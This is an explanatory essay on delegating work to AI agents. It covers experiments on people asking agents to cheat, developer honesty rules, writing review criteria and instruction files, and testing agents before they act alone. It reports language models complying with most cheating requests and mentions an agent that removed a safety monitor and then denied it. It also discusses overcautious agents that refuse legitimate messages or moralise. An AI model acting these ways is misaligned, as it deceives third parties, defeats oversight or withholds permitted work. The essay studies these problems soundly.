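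## Do people keep to their own moral standards when an agent acts for them?

A user's standards cover her conduct as well as the quality of her work. The woman with the late supplier would not pretend that his message had only just reached her. But she might tell her agent to "buy us a few days without upsetting him", and the agent might then make that excuse, even though she had neither lied herself nor asked it to lie.

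### Why delegating might change conduct

People pass up profitable lies partly because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) calls this the moral cost of cheating. Delegation may reduce this cost by somewhat distancing the person from the act. A vague instruction may reduce it further, because the user never has to spell out the wrongdoing, even to herself. One of the paper's examples is a rent-setting algorithm that engaged in unlawful price fixing and was marketed as seizing "every possible opportunity to increase price".

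The user may also expect to share the blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found that people may judge a delegator more leniently after a bad outcome if the task went to a machine rather than another person. When the outcome is good, delegators don't seem to lose a comparable amount of prestige by using a machine. A manager who delegates to an agent could then be blamed less for its failures and still get the usual credit for its successes.

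People may also behave better when an agent acts for them, because they usually instruct it in advance, when nobody is putting pressure on them. A user might tell her agent never to invent an excuse, even though she would invent one herself if an angry customer were on the phone.

### Reporting a die roll through a machine

Köbis and colleagues tested this with a task used in hundreds of studies of cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported each result, earning one cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and someone who always reported a six earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a simple program in one of three ways.

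| Method | What the participant did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Chose what the program should report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program: honest, partly inflated or all sixes | about 50% |
| General goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

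In a second experiment, 801 people could decide whether to delegate at all. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

The researchers had not expected honesty to drop when people gave the program explicit rules. Someone who tells the program to report a six whenever the die shows a two has stated the lie in full, so vagueness can't explain the drop from 95% to 75%, though distance from the act might. The drop also counts against the idea that a cooler mood makes people more honest, at least for this task, because these participants wrote precise instructions in advance and still cheated more. Honesty was lower still when participants gave examples or goals, as one would expect if people cheat more when they can leave the method to the machine.

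Random assignment made the groups comparable, so at least 80 of every 100 people who used the dial (95 minus 15) would have reported honestly themselves but asked the program to cheat to some degree. On the earlier yardstick, this is mainly a shift that affects nearly everyone. It provides little evidence about the slope b, because people who reported for themselves hardly differed in honesty.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect of goals. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. People choosing at random among three sets of examples would have counted as honest 33% of the time. Some participants may also have set the dial one notch short of full accuracy without thinking of it as cheating. However, the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported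 numbers instead of these categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial. It seems safe to conclude that people act less honestly when they give an agent a general goal, but not that the share who are honest falls by 80 points.

### Who refuses a dishonest request?

People mostly instruct personal agents in ordinary language. In the third study, 390 people wrote such instructions for the die-roll task, some for a human agent and some for a machine. Participants classified about 25% of the instructions as requests to cheat, a similar share to that with explicit rules, while independent raters classified 40% that way. It was not clear that participants asked machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to.

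In a fourth study, participants earned money and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Here they did ask machines to cheat slightly more than human agents. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

The agents differed far more. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and to other people, who earned more if they complied. The human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, depending on the task. The models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Giving the models the instructions meant for people, and people those meant for the models, made little difference in the die-roll task.

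If 10 of 100 users asked for full cheating, at these rates human agents would cheat for 3 or 4 of them and the models for 6 to 10. Cheating would increase because the people who used to refuse would no longer be involved, not because users want to cheat more.

The researchers then tried three safeguards of increasing strictness. They reminded the model that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, told it that misreporting the die roll is dishonest, or forbade misreporting "under any circumstances". They put each safeguard in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request.

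The strict ban at the end of the request worked best in both tasks. In the die-roll task, it was the only safeguard that stopped GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 from complying most of the time. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, mostly refused under all six combinations. In the tax task, milder messages at the end of the request also led to mostly honest behaviour, except with Llama.

This result is awkward for developers, because somebody has to foresee each kind of cheating, and a user who wants to cheat will not add the ban herself. It is more useful to a user who wants to keep to her own standards. For example, the woman with the late supplier could end her instructions with "you may not give a false reason for a delay".

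These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about the agents of December 2026. The models also complied less when cheating cost a charity money. They may therefore have obeyed in the die-roll task partly because the lie was trivial, although human agents often refused to tell the same lie.

### Fairer through a representative

Earlier experiments gave more hopeful results. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interactions Are Mediated by Autonomous Agents*, had people divide money directly or by programming a software agent. People made fairer offers through the agent. They also made fairer offers without an agent when they had to decide in advance how to respond to each situation, which supports the idea that planning ahead improves conduct. The researchers' explanation is that planning ahead leads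 people to consider the other side's position and fall back on social norms.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* used a game in which group members risk losing money unless they contribute enough between them. Groups cooperated more when an artificial agent played for each person. Such an agent can work as a commitment, because its user can't decide to hold back halfway through.

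In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2020), Mell, Lucas and colleagues challenged the idea that representatives make people fairer. They found that people's past negotiations affect which tactics they consider acceptable, and that people became more willing to endorse deception after facing a tough opponent. A user might therefore start with a scrupulous agent and loosen its instructions after a few bad deals.

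The hopeful results concern fairness and the die-roll results concern honesty, so they conflict less than they seem to. Someone dividing money has another person to think about, while a false die roll has no obvious victim. If thinking about the other side is what makes people fairer, it can't help in a game without another side. This suggests that delegation is riskiest where the person harmed is out of sight, as with an insurance claim or an expense report. People may also bargain differently as agents come to represent both sides. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine as when they dealt with a person.

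### What developers want an agent to do

Some participants in Project Deal asked for hard bargaining, which is different from asking for dishonesty, so an agent needs some way to tell the two apart. Developers have published relevant rules.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, and everyone else. The principals are Anthropic, businesses that build products on its models, and users. When Claude negotiates for a user, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. On that basis, Claude could keep quiet about the highest price its user would pay, but it could not invent a rival offer.

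Claude's constitution, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, sets a higher standard of honesty than most people live by. Claude should not tell even white lies, and should basically never deceive anyone it interacts with. This standard applies only to Claude's own sincere assertions. Whether Claude may help a user deceive someone else depends on the constitution's rules on harm, under which Claude weighs how likely and severe the damage is and whether it would cause that damage directly. The constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients ask for but follows the safety codes that protect other people.

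A user might want to tell her supplier, falsely, that his message has only just arrived. If she asks the agent for a draft and sends it herself, the lie is hers, and the rules on harm might well allow something so minor. If the agent writes to him as her representative, the lie seems to be the agent's, and the honesty standard forbids it. An email that the agent sends under her name falls between these cases. The supplier doesn't know that an agent wrote it, so he can't discount it as a performance, which is a reason to apply the stricter honesty standard. But he takes it as her statement, not the agent's.

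OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their literal instructions, so that they can act sensibly where the instructions run out. Faithfulness to human intent is the first of the Spec's five values. The Spec covers other people's interests mainly through two other values, minimising harm and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms.

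OpenAI also warns that a model undermines a person's agency when it privately decides what that person "really" wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can suggest that she might regret it, but it should not treat its guess about her later feelings as her decision.

Mowshowitz points out two other changes. The model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly, which is roughly what people did with the dial. Users can also now explicitly override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects, although this may change little in practice.

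Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training may fall short of the constitution's ideals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

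### Should an agent refuse what its user would do?

An agent that refuses to lie does not faithfully reproduce the behaviour of a user who would lie. If users would tell anywhere from zero to five lies in ten emails and every agent tells none, then b is 0 for lying. The agent still matches users who never lie perfectly, so as long as it recognises deception correctly, fidelity is lost only for users who wanted to deceive someone.

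An agent that sees only the user's inbox might refuse to write something true. It might not know, for example, that she was on leave and the message really did reach her late. Askell and Carlsmith treat this kind of error as a real problem and list several versions, including assuming bad intent without reason, moralising unasked and refusing over unlikely harms. A user has some reason to complain if her agent lectures her about an ordinary bluff.

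When a few companies write the rules for agents that act for many millions of people, their view of a borderline case applies almost everywhere at once. An employee who refuses to lie, by contrast, follows his own conscience, and the next employee may judge differently. Critics in Lawfare object that Anthropic's constitution leaves ultimate authority with the company without enough detail on what this means for developers and users. This objection is strongest where reasonable people disagree, as they do about bluffing, and much weaker where the user wants to defraud someone.

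On the other side, the supplier never agreed to deal with an agent that would say anything for its user. People who work for others have always been some check on them, as the human agents in the die-roll task were when they gave up money so that they could report honestly. A perfectly faithful agent removes that check because it carries out its user's worst requests as efficiently as any others. It resembles a sycophantic model in this respect, except that it harms someone other than the user.

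Competition may make such limits hard to keep, because developers with stricter agents could lose customers to those with laxer ones. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Similarly, Hamman and colleagues found that people who had to pick another person to share out money for them tended to pick whoever gave away the least.

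*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes a slower route to the same result. In its mathematical model, people choose AI agents to act for them in dealings with one another. An agent that at first increases cooperation can, over time, make cooperative preferences rarer and so reduce demand for itself. This is a possibility rather than a forecast, because the model holds each person's preferences fixed within an interaction and leaves out the loosening that Köbis and colleagues observed.

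The case for limits seems strongest when the agent's actions could harm someone outside the arrangement who cannot see what is happening, and weakest when the user is risking only her own money or reputation. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to refuse openly, even if it gives no reason, rather than secretly do a poor job on purpose. The woman can then still write to the supplier with her excuse, but she would have to tell the lie herself. In the die-roll experiments, 95% of people who reported the result themselves told the truth.

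## How can a user's standards be written down so that work can be checked?

People can usually tell that a piece of work is wrong before they can say how to fix it. In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use AI tools to write awkward emails, such as a request for a pay rise. Some described the tone they wanted in a word like "polite" or "casual" and got drafts that missed their meaning. Others wrote long prompts but still left out something important, such as the history that made someone a best friend. Yet some participants had firm editing habits. One always replaced "I hope this message finds you well" with a personal greeting, and another always cut long explanations.

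Such habits can become review criteria, which are written tests that a person or program uses to accept or reject an agent's work. But people discover many of their criteria only by looking at the work.

### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave nine people who build products with language models a tool for checking a model's output. The model had picked out names of people, companies and the like from 100 tweets. Participants marked results as good or bad and chose criteria, and the tool then looked for automatic checks that agreed with their marks. Participants needed criteria to mark the results, but they kept revising those criteria as they marked, which Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift.

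Some of the drift came from people adding criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake. People also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any result that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how the model behaved, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. One participant gave bad marks to results that no longer seemed bad, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

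Most participants worked on a task the researchers supplied, so someone judging her own email might drift less. It is also unclear whether changing "all" to "most" improved the rule. The participants may have realised their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered it to what the model could manage. A user can check this by applying the strict version to work she approved before she had an agent. If nearly all of that work passes, relaxing the rule would lower her standard.

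Later work searches for criteria more systematically. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool for people who want a model to score texts as they would. Attune looks for what texts with the same score share and what separates texts with different scores. Using both comparisons guards against mistaking any shared feature for a criterion. If all the emails a user accepts are short, but so are most of those she rejects, shortness can't explain her choices.

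A model can also propose criteria, and eight of the nine participants in the 2024 study were pleasantly surprised by its suggestions. But according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, poor model-written criteria can be worse than having none, and different models produce quite different criteria. It seems safer for the user to cut down a model's list than to adopt it as a finished standard.

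### Interviews, examples and edits

An interview is the quickest way to collect firm rules, including rules for situations that have not come up yet. Yao and colleagues built a system that prompts the user to consider factors such as the relationship and the risks before it writes. In a test with 16 people, its drafts scored 5.81 out of 7 for quality, compared with 4.31 for ordinary chat interfaces. But an interview depends on how well people can describe their preferences, which seemed to be a problem in the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang.

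A user can provide pairs of accepted and rejected examples without explaining her choices. The pairs are most informative when the two versions differ in only one respect, because otherwise nobody can tell which difference mattered. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, two participants marked results before choosing criteria. Both found doing so very useful, and one noticed rules that were missing from the prompt. A third participant, who had started with the criteria, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

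Edits produce such pairs as a by-product of ordinary work, since the draft is what the user rejected and her version is what she accepted. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a method called CIPHER that learns from them without any training of the model:

1. The agent converts the new task into an embedding and finds the most similar past tasks (one or five, depending on the version). Each has a stored description of what the user wanted, such as "informal, short, no closing".
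2. If there are several descriptions, the model merges them into one.
3. The model writes a draft that follows the description.
4. The user edits the draft. The cost is the smallest number of tokens that one would have to insert, delete or replace to get from the draft to her version.
5. If the cost is small, the agent stores the description it used. Otherwise, the model writes a new description that would explain the edits, and the agent stores that.

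The user can read the descriptions and correct them. The table shows the total cost over 200 tasks.

| What the agent used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all tasks, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Descriptions from similar tasks (best version) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The user's true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by almost a third for summaries (37% of the possible improvement) and by 73% for emails (78% of the possible improvement). Using a single description of the user's preferences for all summaries did worse than no learning. The user wanted bullet points for summaries of encyclopedia articles and playful storytelling for summaries of news, so a description that combined them suited neither.

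GPT-4 played the user in these tests and applied its assigned preferences consistently, which real people may not do. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had 30 people each revise ten summaries for children or for busy managers. When GPT-4o received a person's previous edits as examples, its drafts came no closer to the versions people wanted. Its drafts came closer when it kept a written list of preferences, but only eight people tested this, and all of them seemed to be only cutting sentences by then. Edit distance also correlated weakly with people's ratings of the drafts (−0.32). A person may make few edits because the draft is good or because they are tired.

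A criterion about length needs to include a number. In that experiment, GPT-4o correctly inferred that a user had "shortened the summary significantly", but later summaries were no shorter, because it hadn't recorded how long the summary was before or after the edit.

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, object to learning from edits because the draft influences the edited version. The edited wedding vows and apologies that stayed close to the model's style support this. An unedited draft is also ambiguous, since the user may have found it excellent or merely tolerable.

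Their method, PROSE, learns from texts the user wrote without starting from a draft. The model writes its own version using its current description of her preferences, compares the result with hers, corrects the description and tries again. It then splits the description into single traits and drops any that her other texts don't support. PROSE did 33% better than CIPHER on a new benchmark, though a model again simulated the user. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) instead trains the model's weights on edits. For someone who wants review criteria, a readable list of traits is more useful than a retrained model.

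### What form should a criterion take?

**Mechanical checks** suit lengths, formats and required or banned phrases. Participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues preferred code for these, partly because people are bad at judging things like word counts. But code can run correctly and still check the wrong thing. Two participants wanted no hashtags in the results. One meant that "#Nike" should not count as a company, while the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same check for the symbol.

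**Yes-or-no questions** suit anything a reader can point to, such as whether an email says what the recipient has to do. The judge, whether a person or a model, should quote the passage that supports the answer so that the user can check the verdict. Models apply concrete criteria well. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones for particular users, a model judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of criteria (0.89 when corrected for chance agreement). In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge with criteria written for one person preferred the same answer as human raters in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. These pairs were easy, since the raters gave the better answers an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12.

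A judge may also give a verdict that depends little on the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for answers to health questions, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 16.8% of verdicts changed for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by LLaMA. A small model had written the reversed criteria, so some may not have been true opposites, but that can hardly explain such low figures. A user can run the same test by changing "gives a date" to "gives no date" and checking whether the verdict reverses.

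**Graded scales** suit qualities that come in degrees, such as warmth. A single overall score is a poor choice, because human raters disagree about it. When three people rated outreach messages for *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), their scores correlated at only 0.28. An overall score for how well a text suits the user also partly measures general quality. In *APM* (2026), a judge rated a large model's answers 16 to 30% higher for personalisation than a tiny model's, although neither model had any information about the user. Separate scales for each trait work better. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues scored each trait from −2 to 2, and the average correlated at 0.73 with how accurately the agent had described the user's preferences, compared with −0.11 for edit distance.

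**Comparison with a reference piece** suits qualities that the user can't put into words, such as rhythm. The judge reads a few of the user's emails and picks which of two drafts is closer to them. In the experiment by Jangra and colleagues, even GPT-4.1 was often wrong when the same model had written both drafts, so comparison is better for choosing between drafts than for deciding whether one is good enough.

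The high agreement on concrete criteria shows that models can apply written standards much as other readers do. The evidence on whether they can match one particular person's judgement is less encouraging. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) had models predict people's preferences from short descriptions of those people, and found low and inconsistent agreement with the people themselves. Agreement rose above 80% on two-way choices where the model's stated certainty was high. Overall, other people predicted the preferences about as well as the models did, which suggests that the descriptions lacked the necessary information.

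Newer models still differ from human readers. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had three people and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare personalised answers with generic ones. The people found 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. Every model gave higher scores than the people did, and the best model's scores had a correlation of only about 0.37 with theirs. The models also considered 40 to 60% of the facts about a user relevant to a request, while each person chose around 20%. The three people were not the users themselves, so measuring how well a model agrees with a user would require her own verdicts on real drafts.

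### The email example

Suppose the woman with the late supplier tells her agent, "My emails are short and direct." She looks through her old emails to suppliers and finds that almost all of them have 50 words or fewer, open with what she wants and stick to one subject. She turns this into five criteria. The agent's first draft is:

> Hi Tom, thank you for letting us know about the delay. We understand that these things happen, but a customer is waiting on this order, so a two-week delay may be difficult for us. Could you deliver it any sooner?

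After seeing the criteria, the agent writes a second draft:

> Tom, we can't accept two weeks. Deliver by Friday 12 June or we'll cancel the order.

| Criterion | Form | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has at most 50 words | Mechanical | Fails (62) | Passes (16) |
| Has no phrase from a list of padding and hedges | Mechanical | Fails ("perhaps") | Passes |
| Opens with the decision or request | Yes or no, with quotation | Fails | Passes |
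| Says what the reader has to do, and by when | Yes or no, with quotation | Fails (no date) | Passes |
| Deals with one subject | Yes or no | Passes | Passes |

The second draft passes everything, but she would never send it. Tom has supplied her for eight years, she hasn't decided to cancel anything, and when she refuses a request she says why. She hadn't listed any of this because none of her own emails had ever broken those rules. She adds two criteria:

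- An email that refuses something gives the reason, and the judge quotes the message or record that shows the reason is true.
- An email makes no threat, promise or concession that she hasn't approved, and the judge quotes her approval.

The agent could satisfy a criterion that asked only for a reason by inventing one, so the demand for a source is essential. The second draft now fails both new criteria. If the customer's order confirms the date, this version passes all seven:

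> Tom, two weeks is too long because our customer needs the parts on Monday 15 June. Can you get them here by Friday 12 June?

She then tries the criteria on her old emails and finds that the word limit doesn't always work. When Tom's business partner died, she wrote him 120 words, and she wouldn't want an agent to cut them to 50. She therefore applies the limit only to routine messages about orders. CIPHER addresses the same problem by looking up preferences from similar tasks.

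The seven criteria cover part of her style and some of her standards, but not whether she should refuse the delay, which is a matter of judgement. Because the agent has seen the criteria, meeting them is weaker evidence that a draft sounds like her. Style profiles inflated the scores in Sawant's experiment for the same reason.

### Do standing instructions work?

A user can save her written standards in a file for the agent to read before every task. Over 60,000 public software projects already include a file such as AGENTS.md, which describes the project and its conventions for coding agents.

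In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects with such files. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files written by models lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the models'. Both kinds raised the cost of the agents' work by about a fifth on average.

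The instructions in the files clearly changed how the agents worked. Agents used uv, a tool for installing software packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that difference may arise because projects that mention uv are set up for it. But on the same tasks, agents also ran more tests and read more files with the instructions than without them.

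Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result with newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 solved 53.3% of tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The experiment had at most 17 tasks per agent, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the near misses that Khatri examined, the agents made programming mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented. One file included a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set 2.44 times per attempt with that warning and 3.67 times without it, but this is suggestive at best because it comes from a handful of tasks.

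These studies measured success by whether hidden tests passed. Many of a user's standards, such as which tools to use or how to name things, don't affect whether those tests pass. So for someone who wants work done her way, the evidence that agents follow instructions matters more than the flat success rates.

Skills are a more selective kind of instruction file. A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a description and instructions. According to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), the agent first loads only the description, and reads the instructions when they seem relevant to the task. A user could therefore have a skill for emails about orders without it affecting her letters of condolence.

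*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains from skills than the other studies found from general files. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, expert-curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. One likely reason is that these skills explained specialised procedures, while the general files often described things an agent could find for itself. However, the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which probably inflates the average gain. Success rates still fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, typically because the skill prescribed an overly elaborate method. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites another evaluation in which skills did harm when they conflicted with a project's conventions.

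Compact skills raised success by 19.0 percentage points and the most comprehensive ones by only 0.7, though the harder tasks may have had longer documentation. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models follow each requirement less reliably as the list grows. Skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered success by 8 to 12 points, which is a reason for users not to leave the writing entirely to their agents.

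Automattic's *Design Writing* (2026) describes how the company behind WordPress.com applied similar ideas in November 2026. Its design writers made one skill for the text in apps and websites and another for voiceover scripts. Before writing interface text, the agent asks about audience, voice and constraints. If the designer already has a style guide, the agent condenses it into a short brand file. The file contains real examples of the brand's writing rather than adjectives because, in practitioners' experience, descriptions of tone achieve only about 5% of what people expect of them. That figure is an impression, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the email study, in which one-word descriptions caused trouble.

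A program then checks the text against 47 banned words and 33 banned patterns, and the skill flags matters of judgement for a person to review. Factual claims must stay word for word, so that "more than 99.99% uptime since 2005" can't turn into a guarantee. The banned words mostly catch signs of machine writing, and such lists go out of date. For example, models overused "delve" in 2023 but did so much less in 2024. Each brand file records its source and date, and whenever the guide changes, the team condenses it again.

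## How can an agent be tested before it acts, and when should it ask?

Before an agent acts alone, its user can check how often it agrees with her and whether its stated confidence is reliable. This check, called calibration, can show her whether the agent refuses the requests she would refuse. Review criteria can't show that, although they can rule out an email that contains a threat or an invented reason.

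### Testing on past decisions

The user starts by collecting requests she has already decided on, say 200 from suppliers over two years, each with the information she had at the time. She has to remove anything that came later, because a message such as "thanks for the extra week" would reveal her decision to the agent. Decisions she made before she had an agent are best, since its suggestions may have influenced later ones.

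She then sets half of the cases aside. The other half can supply examples, memories and review criteria, but the agent must not see the held-out cases, even by searching her mailbox. Holding out the most recent cases is safer than picking at random. A random split could put messages from a single dispute in both halves, and the agent's real work will also come later than the cases it learned from. If she rewrites the instructions after seeing what the agent got wrong, she needs new cases for the next test, because the held-out ones have now shaped the instructions.

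Before running the agent, she decides some of the held-out cases again without checking what she did the first time. Her agreement with herself shows roughly how much agreement she can expect from an agent, as it did for the digital twins. The agent then decides all the held-out cases, with its ability to send anything switched off. Suppose 100 cases come out like this:

| | Agent accepts | Agent refuses | Total |
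|---|---|---|---|
| User accepted | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| User refused | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Agreement of 84% sounds high, but an agent that accepted everything would reach 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.84, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the agent accepted the same share of requests but picked them at random, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. An agent that accepts everything scores 0, and one that always matches the user scores 1. If the user repeats 92% of her own decisions, with the same share of refusals, her own kappa is 0.75, which is a fairer target than 1. With only 100 cases, the agent's true kappa could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.7, so a small difference between two agents is weak evidence that one is better.

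Figures from a real pilot also look less impressive by this measure. In Utah, a system made by Doctronic recommends whether to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It advised against renewal in the other 28%, and physicians called 31% of these escalations overly cautious. If the physicians would have renewed those prescriptions, overall agreement was 85% and kappa about 0.61. The company also reports that at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of the recommended renewals, but the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had not approved the renewal, so the second review could only raise the figure.

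Kappa counts every disagreement equally, so the last step is to sort the errors by severity. Doctronic did this with a published scale of medical risk. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the disagreements reported in the early months ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". In the supplier example, a wrong refusal might cost $2, because the user can reverse it with a short apology, while a wrong acceptance might cost $40 in compensation to her customer. The agent's eight errors of each kind would then cost $336, including $320 for the wrong acceptances.

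### What does a clean test prove?

Some errors, such as cancelling a contract without permission, are so serious that the user wants to see none at all. If the agent's true rate of serious errors is r, it gets through n cases without one with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an agent makes no serious errors in 60 test cases, the upper bound on its serious error rate is therefore about 5%. With 300 cases, the bound falls to 1%. An agent that handles 200 requests a month would make about ten serious errors a month at a 5% rate. One serious error in the 60 cases would raise the bound to just under 8%.

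The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of those the agent will face, but past cases rarely are. The user's records omit requests that she ignored or settled by phone, and sixty ordinary emails may not include a forged invoice. She can write difficult cases herself, but should count them separately because they don't show how often such problems arise. Suppliers will also adapt, and more of them may mention illness if the agent grants an extra week whenever someone does.

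Users' behaviour changes too. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 reports of agents handling delegated work in ways their users did not expect. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of reports about agents departing from instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about agents wasting resources or stopping at the wrong time rose. These shares don't show whether either problem became more common overall. Mittal and colleagues suggest that users may have responded to better instruction-following by delegating larger tasks. If so, a test on the earlier, smaller tasks would be a poor guide to how an agent handles the larger ones. Users should also repeat the test after every model update.

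### When is asking worth the interruption?

Let p be the agent's chance of being right, L the loss if it is wrong and c the cost of asking. Acting alone costs (1 − p)·L on average, so the agent should act alone when

(1 − p)·L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L

If a question takes $1 worth of the user's time and an error costs $40, the agent should act without asking only if its probability of being right exceeds 0.975. If an error costs $2, the threshold falls to 0.5.

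In the test above, the agent was right in 72 of the 80 cases where it accepted a request, so p is 0.9. Acting alone on an acceptance would cost $4 on average, compared with $1 for asking, so the agent should ask. It was right in only 12 of its 20 refusals, but acting alone on those would cost an average of 0.4 × $2, or $0.80, so it should go ahead. The agent should therefore ask about acceptances but not refusals, even though it gets acceptances right more often. Per 100 requests, this policy costs $96, compared with $336 for never asking and $100 for always asking. Before it could accept requests alone, the agent would need 119 correct acceptances in a row to show with 95% confidence that p exceeds 0.975.

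*Value of Information* (2026) proposes such a rule, in which the agent weighs the request's ambiguity and the harm a mistake would do against the user's time and effort. It criticises the common practice of asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold, because these thresholds don't carry over well to other tasks. This follows from the formula above, where the right threshold depends on c/L.

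The rule assumes that asking always prevents the error. If the user catches only half of the agent's mistakes when asked, a question is worth half as much, and the threshold falls to 0.95. More errors then get through whether the agent asks or not. The rule also treats each decision separately. An agent that has misunderstood the user's policy on late deliveries may repeat the mistake in fifty emails, and a single question could prevent them all. L should also include losses to other people, such as the supplier, which a user may be tempted to leave out.

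Permission doesn't fit the formula. *AgentAbstain* (2026) lists situations where an agent should stop, including ambiguous instructions, contradictory ones and irreversible actions with high stakes. In the first two, the agent has a reason to ask because it is unsure what the user wants. But an agent that is 99% sure the user would agree to cancel a contract still doesn't have her agreement. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that an agent prepare such a commitment, state exactly what it is about to do, and wait for explicit approval.

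An agent can also search the user's records for an answer instead of guessing or asking. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search, ask or continue with other parts of the task. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and that, if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance, so asking becomes more attractive after each failure. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because the user can answer while it carries on.

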